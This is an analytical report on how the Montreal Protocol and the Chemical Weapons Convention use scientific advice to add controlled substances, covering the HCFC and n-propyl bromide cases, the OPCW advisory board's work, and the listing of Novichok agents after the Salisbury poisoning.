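The HFC row leaves out most of the delay. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls in 2009, seven years before the parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026). In November 2026, 22 of the 198 parties, including Iran, Iraq and Algeria, still had not ratified it, according to allAfrica. Even so, the amendment seems to be working, because world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

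Late ratification can make a country's obligations unclear. The amendment took effect for Azerbaijan only in February 2026, when HFC reductions had already begun for other countries, and Azerbaijan asked the parties to confirm which timetable applied to it.

Under both routes, any change must be "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6", which the expert panels carry out every four years. The panels' work is therefore a legal basis for changing the controls, but it is a weak trigger, because a recent assessment is always available and nothing obliges the parties to act on it.

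### London, 1990

When the first assessments appeared in 1989, the Protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. The scientific panel reported that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country complied. It said that to bring the Antarctic ozone layer back towards its natural state, countries would have to eliminate emissions of the fully halogenated CFCs (those with no hydrogen), halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Protocol did not then cover the last two, which are solvents.

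The technology panel, a forerunner of TEAP, assessed whether industry could manage without these chemicals. It concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000 with technology that was available or nearly available.

In London in June 1990 the parties went slightly further and agreed to phase out the CFCs completely by 2000. They did this by adjustment, since the substances were already on the list, and added ten more CFCs and the two solvents by amendment. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, which gave developing countries a reason to accept controls that they could not easily afford.

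In the adjustments, the parties state that they acted "on the basis of assessments". This phrase is poor evidence that the assessments persuaded anyone, because the treaty requires the parties to act on that basis and they repeated the wording in later decisions, such as the *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997).

In May 1989, before the panels had finished their reports, governments meeting in Helsinki declared that they wanted to phase out CFCs by 2000 at the latest. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The political will to end CFCs therefore came before the assessments, although it owed a lot to earlier research on the ozone hole. The panels had more influence on the details. The Helsinki declaration referred only vaguely to "other" ozone-depleting substances, whereas the scientific panel named two solvents and explained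 why phasing out CFCs alone would not be enough.

### The faster HCFC phase-out of 2007

HCFCs were the main stopgap replacement for CFCs, which do more damage to ozone. By the mid-2000s, developing countries' use of HCFCs was growing rapidly. The rules then in force allowed these countries to increase their use until 2015, froze it from 2016 and did not require them to stop until 2040.

A 2005 special report by TEAP and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described this growth and its effect on the climate, since HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. In 2006 the scientific panel calculated how much earlier the ozone layer would recover if HCFC production ended sooner. That autumn the parties asked TEAP to study the options further.

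In March 2007, nine governments, including the United States, Argentina, Brazil and Micronesia, submitted six competing proposals for adjustments. TEAP's new report, published in August, compared an earlier freeze with earlier phase-out dates and estimated the benefit of each for ozone and the climate. In September, in Montreal, the parties agreed that developing countries would freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013 and stop in 2030, ten years earlier than planned, with an allowance for servicing existing equipment averaging 2.5 per cent of the baseline a year from 2030 to 2040.

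Governments had made their proposals five months before the August report, so it can't have prompted them, but it helped governments choose between them by putting figures on each option. TEAP's earlier work and rising concern about the climate probably both did more to start the process, though it is hard to separate the two. Money also mattered, because the deal included a promise of stable and sufficient funding for developing countries.

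### n-propyl bromide and other unlisted substances

The parties first agreed on a procedure for unlisted substances in the late 1990s. A government could report a new chemical that might harm the ozone layer, and the panels would assess the danger and the likely scale of production. In 1999 the parties added bromochloromethane, an obscure solvent and fire-extinguishing agent, to the list.

n-Propyl bromide was a harder case. Companies sold it for cleaning metal and electronics, partly as a replacement for solvents that the Protocol had banned. In 2001 the parties noted TEAP's warning that companies were marketing it aggressively and that use might reach about 40,000 tonnes a year by 2010. They urged governments to consider limiting it to uses with no better alternative, and asked TEAP to report on it every year. In 2006 they asked for more information on where the emissions came from and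 how to reduce them. They never listed the substance, and, as noted earlier, TEAP now reviews it only if specific conditions are met.

No decision explains why, but the chemistry is probably a large part of the reason. n-Propyl bromide lasts only about a month in the air. Much of what escapes in the tropics can reach the stratosphere, because air rises strongly there, whereas most of what escapes in northern Europe breaks down first. The damage per tonne therefore depends on where it is released, but the Protocol assigns each listed substance a single ozone-depleting potential. Governments could have agreed on a rough average, but the uncertainty gave those with doubts a respectable reason to wait.

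Data were also scarce. Governments have to report production only of controlled substances, so TEAP relied largely on what producers and users chose to disclose. Without a listing, there were no official figures to show whether the 40,000-tonne forecast was coming true, and this lack of evidence kept the case for listing weak. Health regulators have since acted against the solvent for other reasons. The European Union, for example, has required users to get authorisation since 2020 because the chemical can harm reproduction.

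In 2001 the parties also asked the Secretariat how other treaties add substances more quickly. The request did not lead to a faster procedure, and adding a substance still requires an amendment. The parties have kept asking for information on the wider group of very short-lived substances, most recently in 2024, when they requested an update on the most widely used ones.

Some governments oppose even asking the panels for an assessment. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that the panels assess nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol, although n-propyl bromide is also outside it. Bahrain, supported by six other countries, objected that new commitments could put existing work at risk, and pointed out that much nitrous oxide comes from farming, on which many developing economies depend. Russia wrongly denied that the gas had any connection with ozone.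 Nitrous oxide breaks down in the stratosphere into compounds that destroy ozone. Switzerland, the EU, Britain and South Africa were open to future talks, but Lesotho withdrew its proposal, saying that African countries needed to discuss it further among themselves.

### The November 2026 meeting

The parties adopted 22 decisions in Kigali, and none of the outcomes in the Ozone Secretariat's summary changed a control or added a substance. The parties failed to agree even on extra voluntary tools for dealing with illegal trade.

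None of the draft decisions that governments had put forward by August 2026 dealt with feedstock, which is the most striking omission. Governments had postponed a decision on it the year before, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), and the study by Reimann and colleagues gave them new evidence in April 2026.

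The study came out only weeks before the deadline for a 2026 adjustment, too late to lead to one. An adjustment needed six months' notice, but an ordinary decision asking companies to report their leaks did not. The parties may be waiting for the full assessments at the end of the year. If they still do nothing in 2027, they can't reasonably blame a lack of evidence.

### Evidence and political will

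Counting only the reports that led to action overstates TEAP's record. Parties tend to request a study once some of them already want to act, so a decision that follows a report may have had enough support without it. In both 1990 and 2007, governments had made commitments or proposals before the decisive technical report arrived. The n-propyl bromide case also suggests that political support matters, since repeated requests for information did not lead to a listing when no group of governments was prepared to push for one.

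The difference in procedure explains only part of this. The 2007 decision could use the fast route, while controlling n-propyl bromide required an amendment. But the parties have amended the Protocol five times, including in 1990 to control two solvents with far larger markets.

Even so, the panels gave governments information they lacked, as well as confirming what they already wanted. A government that favoured a phase-out in principle might not know whether hospitals or refrigerator makers could cope with a particular date. TEAP could answer that with some authority because its members knew the industries. Its answer made it harder for opponents to claim that a phase-out was impossible, and gave supporters a date they could defend. The Multilateral Fund then dealt with the objection that poorer countries couldn't afford the substitutes.

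TEAP's findings have therefore worked best when some governments were already willing to make a proposal and the main doubt was feasibility, and badly when no government wanted to propose anything. If the parties had been required to vote whenever the panels found an unlisted substance harmful, n-propyl bromide might still not have been listed, but governments would have had to openly reject the listing instead of asking for another report.

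## What the chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board may examine

TEAP answers governments' questions directly, in meetings that all the parties can attend. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the SAB instead reports to the OPCW's Director-General, who then advises the member states.

States argued for years over this arrangement. France proposed a scientific council in 1987, during negotiations on the Convention, so that the treaty could adapt to new science. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the negotiators came to agree that the OPCW would need scientific advice, but they left vague how the Director-General and the states would share responsibility for it. A preparatory commission failed to settle the matter in four years, and states adopted the board's terms of reference only in December 1997, seven months after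 the Convention took effect.

### Membership and reporting line

Under the 2011 edition of the OPCW's terms of reference, any member state may nominate experts. The Director-General chooses 25 of the nominees after consulting the states. The members must together cover the relevant sciences, and each region must get a fair share of the seats. Members serve three-year terms, with at most two in a row.

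SAB members sit as independent individuals, but many have government employers. Going by the attendance list in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022), at least seven of the 18 members who attended in June 2022 worked for armed forces, defence ministries or military research institutes. One worked for a chemical company, BASF. TEAP doesn't admit current government representatives. The SAB would struggle to follow a rule excluding all government employees, because few people outside government laboratories have handled nerve agents.

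The board meets in closed session, and observers need the Director-General's written permission. Members sign secrecy agreements because they may see confidential documents. They adopt their reports by consensus. If they can't agree on conclusions or recommendations, the report should reflect minority views "as appropriate", a looser rule than TEAP's.

When a subject needs more time, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group with a specific question and a deadline. A board member chairs the group, and the Director-General can appoint outside experts to it. The board reviews the group's report and may comment on it, but must attach it unaltered to its own annual report. Past groups have worked on verification, toxins and the convergence of chemistry and biology.

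The Director-General has a good deal of control over the board. He can put any relevant subject on its agenda, call extra meetings and dismiss a member for just cause, and the board's formal messages to states go through his staff. But he would find it hard to suppress a finding. The board may report on relevant scientific developments without a request. The OPCW also publishes the board's session reports, and the chair often briefs governments, as the list of documents on the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page shows.

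The board's role is more tightly limited on the Schedules, where its stated role is to advise on changes that a government has already proposed. Nothing in its terms prevents it from saying that an unlisted chemical belongs in a Schedule, but no government has to respond. The terms also call for its advice on proposals only "as necessary", so it seems the board need not be consulted on every proposal.

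### How the board follows the science

The board must meet once a year and often meets more than that, as in 2022, when it held three sessions. Talks by OPCW staff, outside scientists and the members themselves take up much of each session. In September 2022 the speakers included Christine Picard, a biologist who studies the use of blowflies to collect evidence. Her group had found traces of phosphorus compounds, the class that includes nerve agents, in the flies' guts two weeks after they fed, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2022). Like TEAP, the board has no instruments of its own and depends on what its members and guests present.

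The board's work also depends on donations. When states set up the board, they agreed to pay for travel to one meeting a year and allowed further meetings only if these cost the OPCW nothing. The OPCW has since repeatedly asked for voluntary contributions. Donors may therefore have some influence over which subjects get extra attention.

Every five years the member states hold a Review Conference to examine how the Convention is working, and the board prepares a report on science for it. For the May 2023 conference, board members drafted text in subgroups and then went through all the recommendations together to make sure everyone agreed. They also ran two workshops, one on AI in chemistry and one on trends in the chemical industry. The industry workshop took place at a BASF plant in Antwerp, and eight of its nine speakers came from industry.

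The Director-General publishes a response to the board's report. In 2023 the two documents bore the same date, so states could read them together. He shared the board's concern that scientists have published very little about the chemicals most recently added to the Schedules (OPCW, 2023). His predecessor supported all of the board's recommendations in 2018. Such support commits the Director-General's staff but not the states. The Director-General also answers some of the reports on ordinary sessions, as in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Seventh Session* (2023).

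The Director-General can also ask the board a specific question. Two such requests, on tear gas and on chemical variants, show how much the board can do without any change to the Schedules.

### Which chemicals count as tear gas

The Convention allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas, but forbids their use as a method of warfare. States must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control. The treaty doesn't list these chemicals, but defines a riot control agent as any unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling physical effects which "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. Without a list, governments might not know what to declare, and some could falsely describe a more harmful chemical as tear gas.

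In 2013 the Director-General asked the board to check a draft list of chemicals that might fit the definition. *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*, by Timperley, Forman and colleagues, most of whom were board members, describes what the board did. The candidates included 14 chemicals that states had declared since 1997. Others came from a list that one of the board's working groups drafted in 2001, and from a 2013 survey of agents that people had researched or could buy. The board added 13 more that it thought someone might use. By the end of a second review in 2017, it had considered 60 chemicals.

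The board read the toxicology literature on each chemical to check whether its effects came on quickly and wore off soon after exposure. It rejected any chemical whose effects might be irreversible. It also rejected chloropicrin, which is in Schedule 3, because by definition a scheduled chemical can't be a riot control agent.

These judgements assume that people meet a thin cloud outdoors and can walk away from it. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that a high concentration of the same chemicals in a closed room can do permanent harm or kill. The evidence was also uneven. A British inquiry into CS, probably the most common tear gas, had advised officials to study such chemicals much as they would a new drug, but many of the candidates had not been studied this way.

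Only 17 of the 60 chemicals met the definition of a riot control agent, including CS and several of the compounds that make chillies hot. The other 43 included three with a history of use in riot control. One was Adamsite, an arsenic compound that the board had already advised against in 1999.

The OPCW gave states the 17 names in 2014 as a reference for their declarations, and in 2017 the Director-General encouraged governments to consider the list when reviewing their policies. The list isn't binding or exhaustive. Timperley and colleagues don't report whether any state changed its declaration because of it, so its effect is hard to judge. Still, a government that declared Adamsite today would have to explain why it disagreed with the board.

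The board took the same approach to fentanyl and other drugs that act on the central nervous system. Some governments were interested in spraying such drugs to knock people out, which raised the question of whether this could count as law enforcement. The board advised that these chemicals are not riot control agents, because they do much more than irritate. It also warned that the margin between an incapacitating dose and a lethal one can be very small when the drugs are released as an aerosol.

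Board members had been considering the subject since 2010. By 2018 they called the technical discussion "exhausted", as the facts hadn't changed. The remaining question was political, and in December 2021 the member states adopted an understanding that aerosolised use of these chemicals is incompatible with law enforcement. The Director-General said the board's advice had been valuable, but the science had been settled for at least three years by then. The states also narrowed an exemption without adding anything to the Schedules. The CWC Coalition (2023), a network of campaign groups, pointed out that the Schedules still covered only one chemical of this kind, the hallucinogen BZ.

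### Variants of listed chemicals

Even when a chemical is listed in a Schedule, it can be unclear exactly what the entry covers. For example, the board has had to advise on what counts as ricin. In 2015 the Director-General asked the board about two broader problems.

One concerned isotopic labelling, in which chemists replace some atoms in a molecule with a different isotope of the same element, such as deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. This makes the molecule easier to trace in experiments and barely changes its chemistry. The other concerned stereoisomers, which are molecules with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space, like a left and a right glove.

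The Schedules identify chemicals by name or by a description of a family, together with registry numbers from the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), which catalogues substances in the scientific literature. An isotopically labelled version or a single stereoisomer of a listed chemical may have a different CAS number, or none, so anyone who checks only the numbers will miss it.

The wording of the entries also caused problems. Sarin contains a methyl group, one carbon atom with three hydrogens. Some people had argued that "methyl" means ordinary hydrogen only, so sarin with deuterium in that group was not in any Schedule. They also argued that sarin with deuterium in its other carbon group belonged in Schedule 2 rather than Schedule 1. Both versions are probably as dangerous as ordinary sarin.

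The board rejected this reading in the OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016). It recommended that whether an entry covers a molecule should depend on the molecule's parent structure, meaning which atoms it has and how they connect. If a chemical is in a Schedule, all its labelled forms and stereoisomers are in the same Schedule, whatever their CAS numbers.

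Its best argument concerned ordinary sulfur mustard. About 5 per cent of the molecules naturally contain a heavier isotope of sulfur than the one the CAS number is based on, so on the narrow reading, part of any batch would fall outside the entry for sulfur mustard. Mixtures raise a similar problem. Weapons makers have filled munitions with a 60:40 blend of sulfur mustard and a related agent. Both ingredients are in Schedule 1, but the blend has its own CAS number, which the Schedules omit.

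Stereoisomers were less straightforward, because their effects on the body can differ a lot. One form of the nerve agent VX is about 13 times as toxic to mice as its mirror image, and one form of BZ is at least 20 times as potent in dogs as the other. The board still recommended treating them alike, because standard production methods yield both forms together and the weaker form is still harmful.

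On the narrow reading, a state might have avoided declaring labelled mustard gas and submitting it to inspection, but the general ban would still have applied. The board therefore overstated the problem when it warned that states could stockpile the gas "arguably legitimately". The gap was also small in practice, because labelled agents are expensive, difficult to make and mostly found in small quantities in research laboratories.

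Interpreting an existing entry to include variants of the listed chemical can close a gap of this kind without a proposal or vote to change the list. It also covers a huge number of variants at once, including ones that nobody has made yet. But it works only where people can accept that the variant is really the listed chemical in another form, so no reading of the sarin entry could cover a poison with a different core structure.

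The advice doesn't bind states either. The board had cautioned against relying on CAS numbers in 2008 and 2012, but the Director-General still had to ask the board again in 2015. In 2016 the board also made a more practical recommendation, to add data on labelled variants to the OPCW's reference database so that analysts could recognise them in a sample.

### Wider families and software to recognise them

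In June 2022 Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University in Washington, suggested to the board that the Schedules should cover more chemicals. States had recently added four entries to Schedule 1, three of them for Novichok-type nerve agents. Costanzi argued that the additions left out some closely related compounds. The new entries include one compound with a guanidine group, a branch with three nitrogen atoms, but chemists know of similar compounds that no entry covers. He proposed listing whole families of these compounds. He also proposed listing the precursors of the new Novichok families, as the Schedules already do for older nerve agents.

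The board discussed how large such families should be. Someone noted that allowing carbon chains of up to ten atoms, as the new entries do, might already be too much, because it greatly increases the number of compounds that the OPCW's designated laboratories may have to handle. There are 879 open-chain groups of one to ten carbon atoms, straight or branched, but only eight with four or fewer. A family with two positions that can each take any of the 879 has more than 770,000 members. The laboratories have reference data for very few of these, and an OPCW chemist told the same session that the data for the newly listed chemicals were less complete than for the rest of Schedule 1.

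A narrower family of chemicals is easier to police but leaves out more related chemicals. The board's report records the discussion without recommending either course. Costanzi pointed out that some of the missing precursors are on the control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls. This helps control trade in them but doesn't subject them to OPCW inspection.

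Costanzi's group was also developing software for customs officers and others who apply these lists. Family definitions are hard for non-chemists to interpret, and the same substance can have many names and numbers. The prototype helps users identify a chemical and check whether it is on a control list. The group was building it with the Stimson Center, a think tank, and with funding from the Canadian government. Such a program could also recognise labelled variants and stereoisomers if its designers follow the parent-structure rule.

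The board thought the tool would be valuable. The tool would make existing entries easier to enforce, but it wouldn't find dangerous chemicals that the lists miss. Jonathan Forman, a former secretary to the board, discussed these unlisted chemicals at the same session. He said that no list can be complete because the number of possible chemicals is unlimited. He described using computational chemistry and machine learning to predict a chemical's properties and the pattern it would produce in a laboratory instrument, so that analysts might identify it without a reference sample.

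### The board's work on AI

The board's 2018 report to the Review Conference had a section on AI, and its 2023 report recommended monitoring the subject closely. In 2024 the board recommended a temporary working group, and the Director-General set one up (OPCW, 2025). The group worked from January to December 2025 and had 15 members, drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. It held its last full meeting in September (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025), and its findings appeared the following March in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

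The group found that AI already helps chemists plan how to make a molecule and predict how toxic it will be. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison. The group was also concerned about remotely operated automated laboratories. As these spread, a weapons programme may need fewer skilled chemists, which could make some traditional signs of such a programme less useful.

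The group made 16 recommendations, but did not recommend that states change the Schedules. Many of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors, and others concern detection. The group recommended that the OPCW list signs of AI misuse, which might include unusual queries on chemical synthesis platforms. The OPCW would need help from the companies that run those platforms, since they are the most likely to have such evidence. The group also wanted the OPCW to keep a list of these companies, with special attention to platforms that anyone can use without verification.

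The group concluded that AI is changing too quickly for any single, time-limited assessment to be enough. It recommended continued monitoring by OPCW staff, outside experts or smaller groups of board members. This recommendation matters because the group's own mandate had ended before the report came out.

Its most ambitious suggestion was that the OPCW explore using AI to map chemicals that resemble known warfare agents. The software would look for new ways to make those agents, particularly from unscheduled ingredients, and predict properties such as toxicity, stability and ease of detection. The OPCW could then look for gaps before anyone used them in an attack.

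Chemists would still have to check the predictions, which are likely to be least reliable for molecules unlike those the software was trained on. An accurate map would also be dangerous, because it would point weapons makers to toxic chemicals that inspectors don't routinely look for. The OPCW could keep the map secret, but the Schedules are public, so states could not add a newly discovered agent by name without revealing that it works.

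## How chemicals are added to the weapons treaty's Schedules

Member states first changed the Schedules in November 2019, 22 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. They added the Novichok nerve agents, which the Scientific Advisory Board had discussed as early as 2011. The formal procedure for adding a chemical can take less than a year, so most of the delay came before any government started it.

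### The simplified procedure

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways of changing the treaty. Amending the main text requires a special conference, which is held only if at least a third of the member states want one. A majority of all member states must vote in favour and none against, so a single government can block an amendment by attending and voting no. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect.

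The Schedules are in an annex, and paragraphs 4 and 5 set a lighter procedure for changing them:

1. Any member state may send a proposal to the Director-General, with the information needed to judge it. No other government has to support it.
2. Within 60 days the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the Convention and its implementation, and sends the evaluation to all member states.
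3. Within 90 days the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees the OPCW between annual conferences, recommends that states adopt or reject the proposal.
4. Member states then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
5. If any state objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies everyone of an approved change. It takes effect for all member states 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

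If nobody objects, the process takes at most 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days, plus a few days for sending notices. This total leaves out the Director-General's 60-day evaluation because it appears to run at the same time as the Council's 90 days. The wording is a little ambiguous, and if the Council's period began only when the evaluation arrived, the total would be 420 days. The Council dealt with the two Novichok proposals 90 and 88 days after governments submitted them, which fits the 360-day reading.

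The chemical weapons treaty has a much stronger procedure than the ozone treaty, which requires an amendment to add a substance. States can add a new chemical to the Schedules in about a year, and the listing binds every member without ratification. A single objection delays a proposal but doesn't block it.

Article XV doesn't mention the SAB, and not even the Director-General can make a proposal.

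### What was public before 2018

The fullest account of the Novichok listing is *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Alexander Kelle worked at the OPCW during most of these events. He traces public discussion of a new kind of Soviet nerve agent back to at least 1995. In 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, published a book that included chemical structures. Reference books on chemical weapons from about the same time also gave structures for Novichoks, but the sources contradicted one another.

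Some of the molecules had appeared in Soviet chemistry papers and patents around 1970, which mentioned pesticides but not weapons. According to Kelle, nobody had published verifiable data on how toxic the supposed agents were, how to detect them or how to treat a victim. The main exception came in 2016, when scientists at an OPCW-designated laboratory described the readings one compound produced in a laboratory instrument. They called it a Novichok, but readers could not independently check that.

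The SAB considered Mirzayanov's book in April 2011. It concluded "that there has been no confirmation of the author's claims", according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The board returned to the subject in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), written for the 2013 Review Conference. It noted that some of the structures fell under a broad entry in Schedule 2 but others were in no Schedule, and that the compounds were reportedly very toxic and had no recorded industrial use.

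Those are close to the grounds for putting a chemical in Schedule 1, so the board had described the gap quite precisely in a report that went to every member state. But it said it had too little peer-reviewed information to make a technical assessment. According to an OPCW paper for the same conference, the board made no specific recommendation to review or amend the Schedules, although some observers had proposed this. The board pointed out that the general ban would cover any such chemical anyway.

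Peer review is a sensible standard for most of the board's work, but it works poorly for secret weapons. Scientists in a secret programme don't submit their results to journals, and outsiders can't easily or lawfully make the agents to check the results. If the board had applied the standard strictly, it could never have assessed an agent that a state had kept secret.

At least some governments that knew more and could have helped preferred silence, though the evidence for this is rather thin. In Law in Action's blog post *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, the arms control scholar Gregory Koblentz recalls that people feared "a Pandora's box" if states listed Novichoks. The post also reports that the United States classified the agents as top secret for years and that Western countries wanted to limit public knowledge of them. This is good reason to think that governments withheld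 information, but it doesn't show that anyone asked the board to drop the subject.

### From Salisbury to a formal proposal

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Nine days later Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was very probably involved, either directly or because it had lost control of its materials. Britain also accused Russia of having failed for many years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusations and suggested that Britain use the Convention's formal procedure for clarifying such disputes, but Britain asked the OPCW for technical help instead.

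An OPCW team collected its own samples. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports that two designated laboratories confirmed that three people in hospital had been exposed to a toxic chemical. The OPCW announced in April that the chemical matched the one Britain had identified, but didn't call it a Novichok. According to Kelle, the word still appears in neither the Schedules nor the OPCW's guidance on the listed chemicals.

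Diplomats soon began to ask about the Schedules. On 4 April Guatemala became the first government to ask whether the incident might lead states to use Article XV. Two weeks later Italy wanted the OPCW's staff and the SAB to propose measures, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change to the Schedules. Kelle observes that these governments hadn't fully understood that one or more of them would have to make the proposal.

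The Director-General asked the board for advice, and on 2 May he asked member states for information on new nerve agents. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, though other governments may have shared information confidentially. Russia sent copies of scientific papers and patents, several of which it had already cited to suggest that Western countries had invented the agents. Kelle says the documents couldn't support that claim, because the patents mostly concerned treatments or protective measures and only mentioned Novichoks in long lists of poisons.

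The board replied in early July. It still couldn't verify which of the published structures were real Novichoks, and it found no commercial source or use for any of the families it reviewed. But this time it recommended that states consider whether to change the Schedules. It also urged them to give the OPCW's staff more information, without helping anyone make the agents.

By then the agent had harmed two more people, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury. At the end of June they found a discarded perfume bottle that contained it. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Sturgess sprayed some on her wrists, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later.

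The open literature had hardly improved between 2012 and July 2018, so the board didn't change its advice because of new publications. By July 2018 the board had laboratory confirmation that someone had used an unlisted poison, and the Director-General had asked it a direct question. Either of these might have been enough to change its advice. But if the board could recommend considering a listing without peer-reviewed data in 2018, it could at least have asked governments for confidential data in 2012.

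### Two rival proposals

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018. It covered two very broad families of phosphorus compounds. Each family has a fixed core and four positions that can vary, and each position can hold a group of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle reports an estimate of 3 × 10¹¹ possible molecules, without counting ring-shaped groups or salts. The arithmetic is easy to check for one family. There are 879 possible open-chain groups for each position, and two of the positions are interchangeable, so

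$$\frac{879^4}{2} \approx 3 \times 10^{11}.$$

The proposers gave one example for each family, and both had the longest chains the definition allowed. Nobody had previously linked either molecule to Novichoks in print. Diplomats who supported the proposal said that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the families, but the proposal didn't identify the molecule. Russia and other critics replied that such broad families probably included chemicals of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might still not be enough.

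Russia submitted its own five-part proposal on 29 November. It covered the phosphorus compounds more narrowly and mostly named individual molecules, but it also included other kinds of chemicals. Academic researchers thought both proposals left out some types of new agent.

The Council approved the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but didn't block it. The Council had never before approved a change to Schedule 1 (Sanders-Zakre 2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*). On 25 February the Council voted to reject the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of its five elements didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted the elements as a package, the other four were rejected too.

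Russia objected to the first decision on 9 April, five days before the 90 days ran out. Burundi objected to the second decision the same day, which kept the Russian proposal under consideration. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November.

The months in between allowed a compromise. Russia held talks with the three other proposers and submitted a modified proposal in September, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The United States and Britain reacted positively to Russia's suggested changes to the disputed fifth group, according to CBW Events (2019), which reports on the treaty's conferences. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Russia had dropped its opposition after other states accepted its additions, according to Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

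In the compromise, Russia added only one related nerve agent and a group of carbamates to the joint proposal. These carbamates are toxic chemicals that contain no phosphorus and aren't Novichoks. The other compounds Russia named were already within the joint proposal's families, so the combined text gives them as further examples.

### The 600 days

The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the dates of the main steps for the joint proposal, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the last two. They allow a comparison with the limits in Article XV:

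| Step | Limit | Joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Council recommendation, including the Director-General's evaluation | 90 days | 90 days |
| Recommendation to end of objection period | 90 days | Russia objected after 85 days |
| Objection to Conference decision | Next session | 232 days |
| Decision to notification | None | 13 days |
| Notification to entry into force | 180 days | 180 days |
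| Total | 360 days if nobody objects | 600 days |

The change took effect on 7 June 2020. Without Russia's objection, it could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier. But the listing ended up with Russia's agreement, which had some value when the treaty's members were accusing each other of using chemical weapons. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), the Director-General reminded governments that they didn't need to ratify anything.

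Ten years passed between Mirzayanov's book and the first proposal, much longer than even the 600 days under Article XV, so speeding up the Article XV process would have made little difference to the total time.

### Where the process failed

The Convention's members learned of the agents publicly only because a scientist and former insider published a warning, which the board read. No inspector or routine declaration had revealed them.

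The board could not make a sound assessment because it had no data it could trust. In 2012 it told every member state that a possibly dangerous class of unlisted chemicals might exist, but it buried the warning in a long report and attached no recommendation. A government that wanted to do nothing could read this as a reason to wait for better evidence.

The main failure was that no government proposed adding the agents to the Schedules. Any member could have done so alone, and the United States evidently knew something about the agents, since it had classified them. If Britain believed before 2018 that Russia was hiding an old programme, it could have acted on that belief too. States' secrecy also caused much of the trouble at the assessment stage, so it would be unfair to blame the scientists for lacking evidence.

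It is much less certain that an earlier listing would have prevented the poisonings. The general ban already made them illegal, and a government prepared to hide a weapons programme wouldn't have declared it because of a new entry in Schedule 1. Listing has the more modest benefit of requiring states to declare facilities that make the chemicals, even for defensive research, and letting the OPCW inspect them. Kelle infers that the 2019 changes affected some states in this way, though the number isn't public.

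A listing also encourages laboratories to prepare to identify a chemical. The board had warned in the OPCW's 2012 report that inspection teams couldn't test for unlisted chemicals on site and had to send samples to designated laboratories. It called this a weakness in detecting the return of chemical weapons. After the listing, the OPCW added data on several of the new chemicals to the database its analysts use. However, designated laboratories can identify an unlisted chemical when the case is important enough, as they did within weeks for the Salisbury agent.

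The Schedules soon needed updating again. In August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, who survived. The new entries covered enormous families of chemicals, but OPCW analysis found that this next known attack used a nerve agent that was in no Schedule, though it combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Whoever made it may not have chosen it to avoid the Schedules, since it could have come from older stocks or research.

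### The case for keeping such agents unlisted

Governments had a serious reason for their silence. Before 2018, anyone trying to copy the Soviet agents would have found contradictory structures and had no reliable way to tell which ones worked. A Schedule 1 entry is public and endorsed by governments with large chemical defence programmes, so a would-be poisoner could use it to identify the correct structures. According to Kelle, states often raised this worry in 2018 and 2019, when they discussed the board's advice and the two proposals.

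Koblentz also says governments feared that listing the agents would require them to regulate the precursors (the ingredients) as well. Doing so could burden ordinary chemical firms and might reveal how to make the weapons. The 2019 changes avoided this problem by adding no new precursors to Schedule 1, but this left the gap in precursor controls that Costanzi later pointed out to the board.

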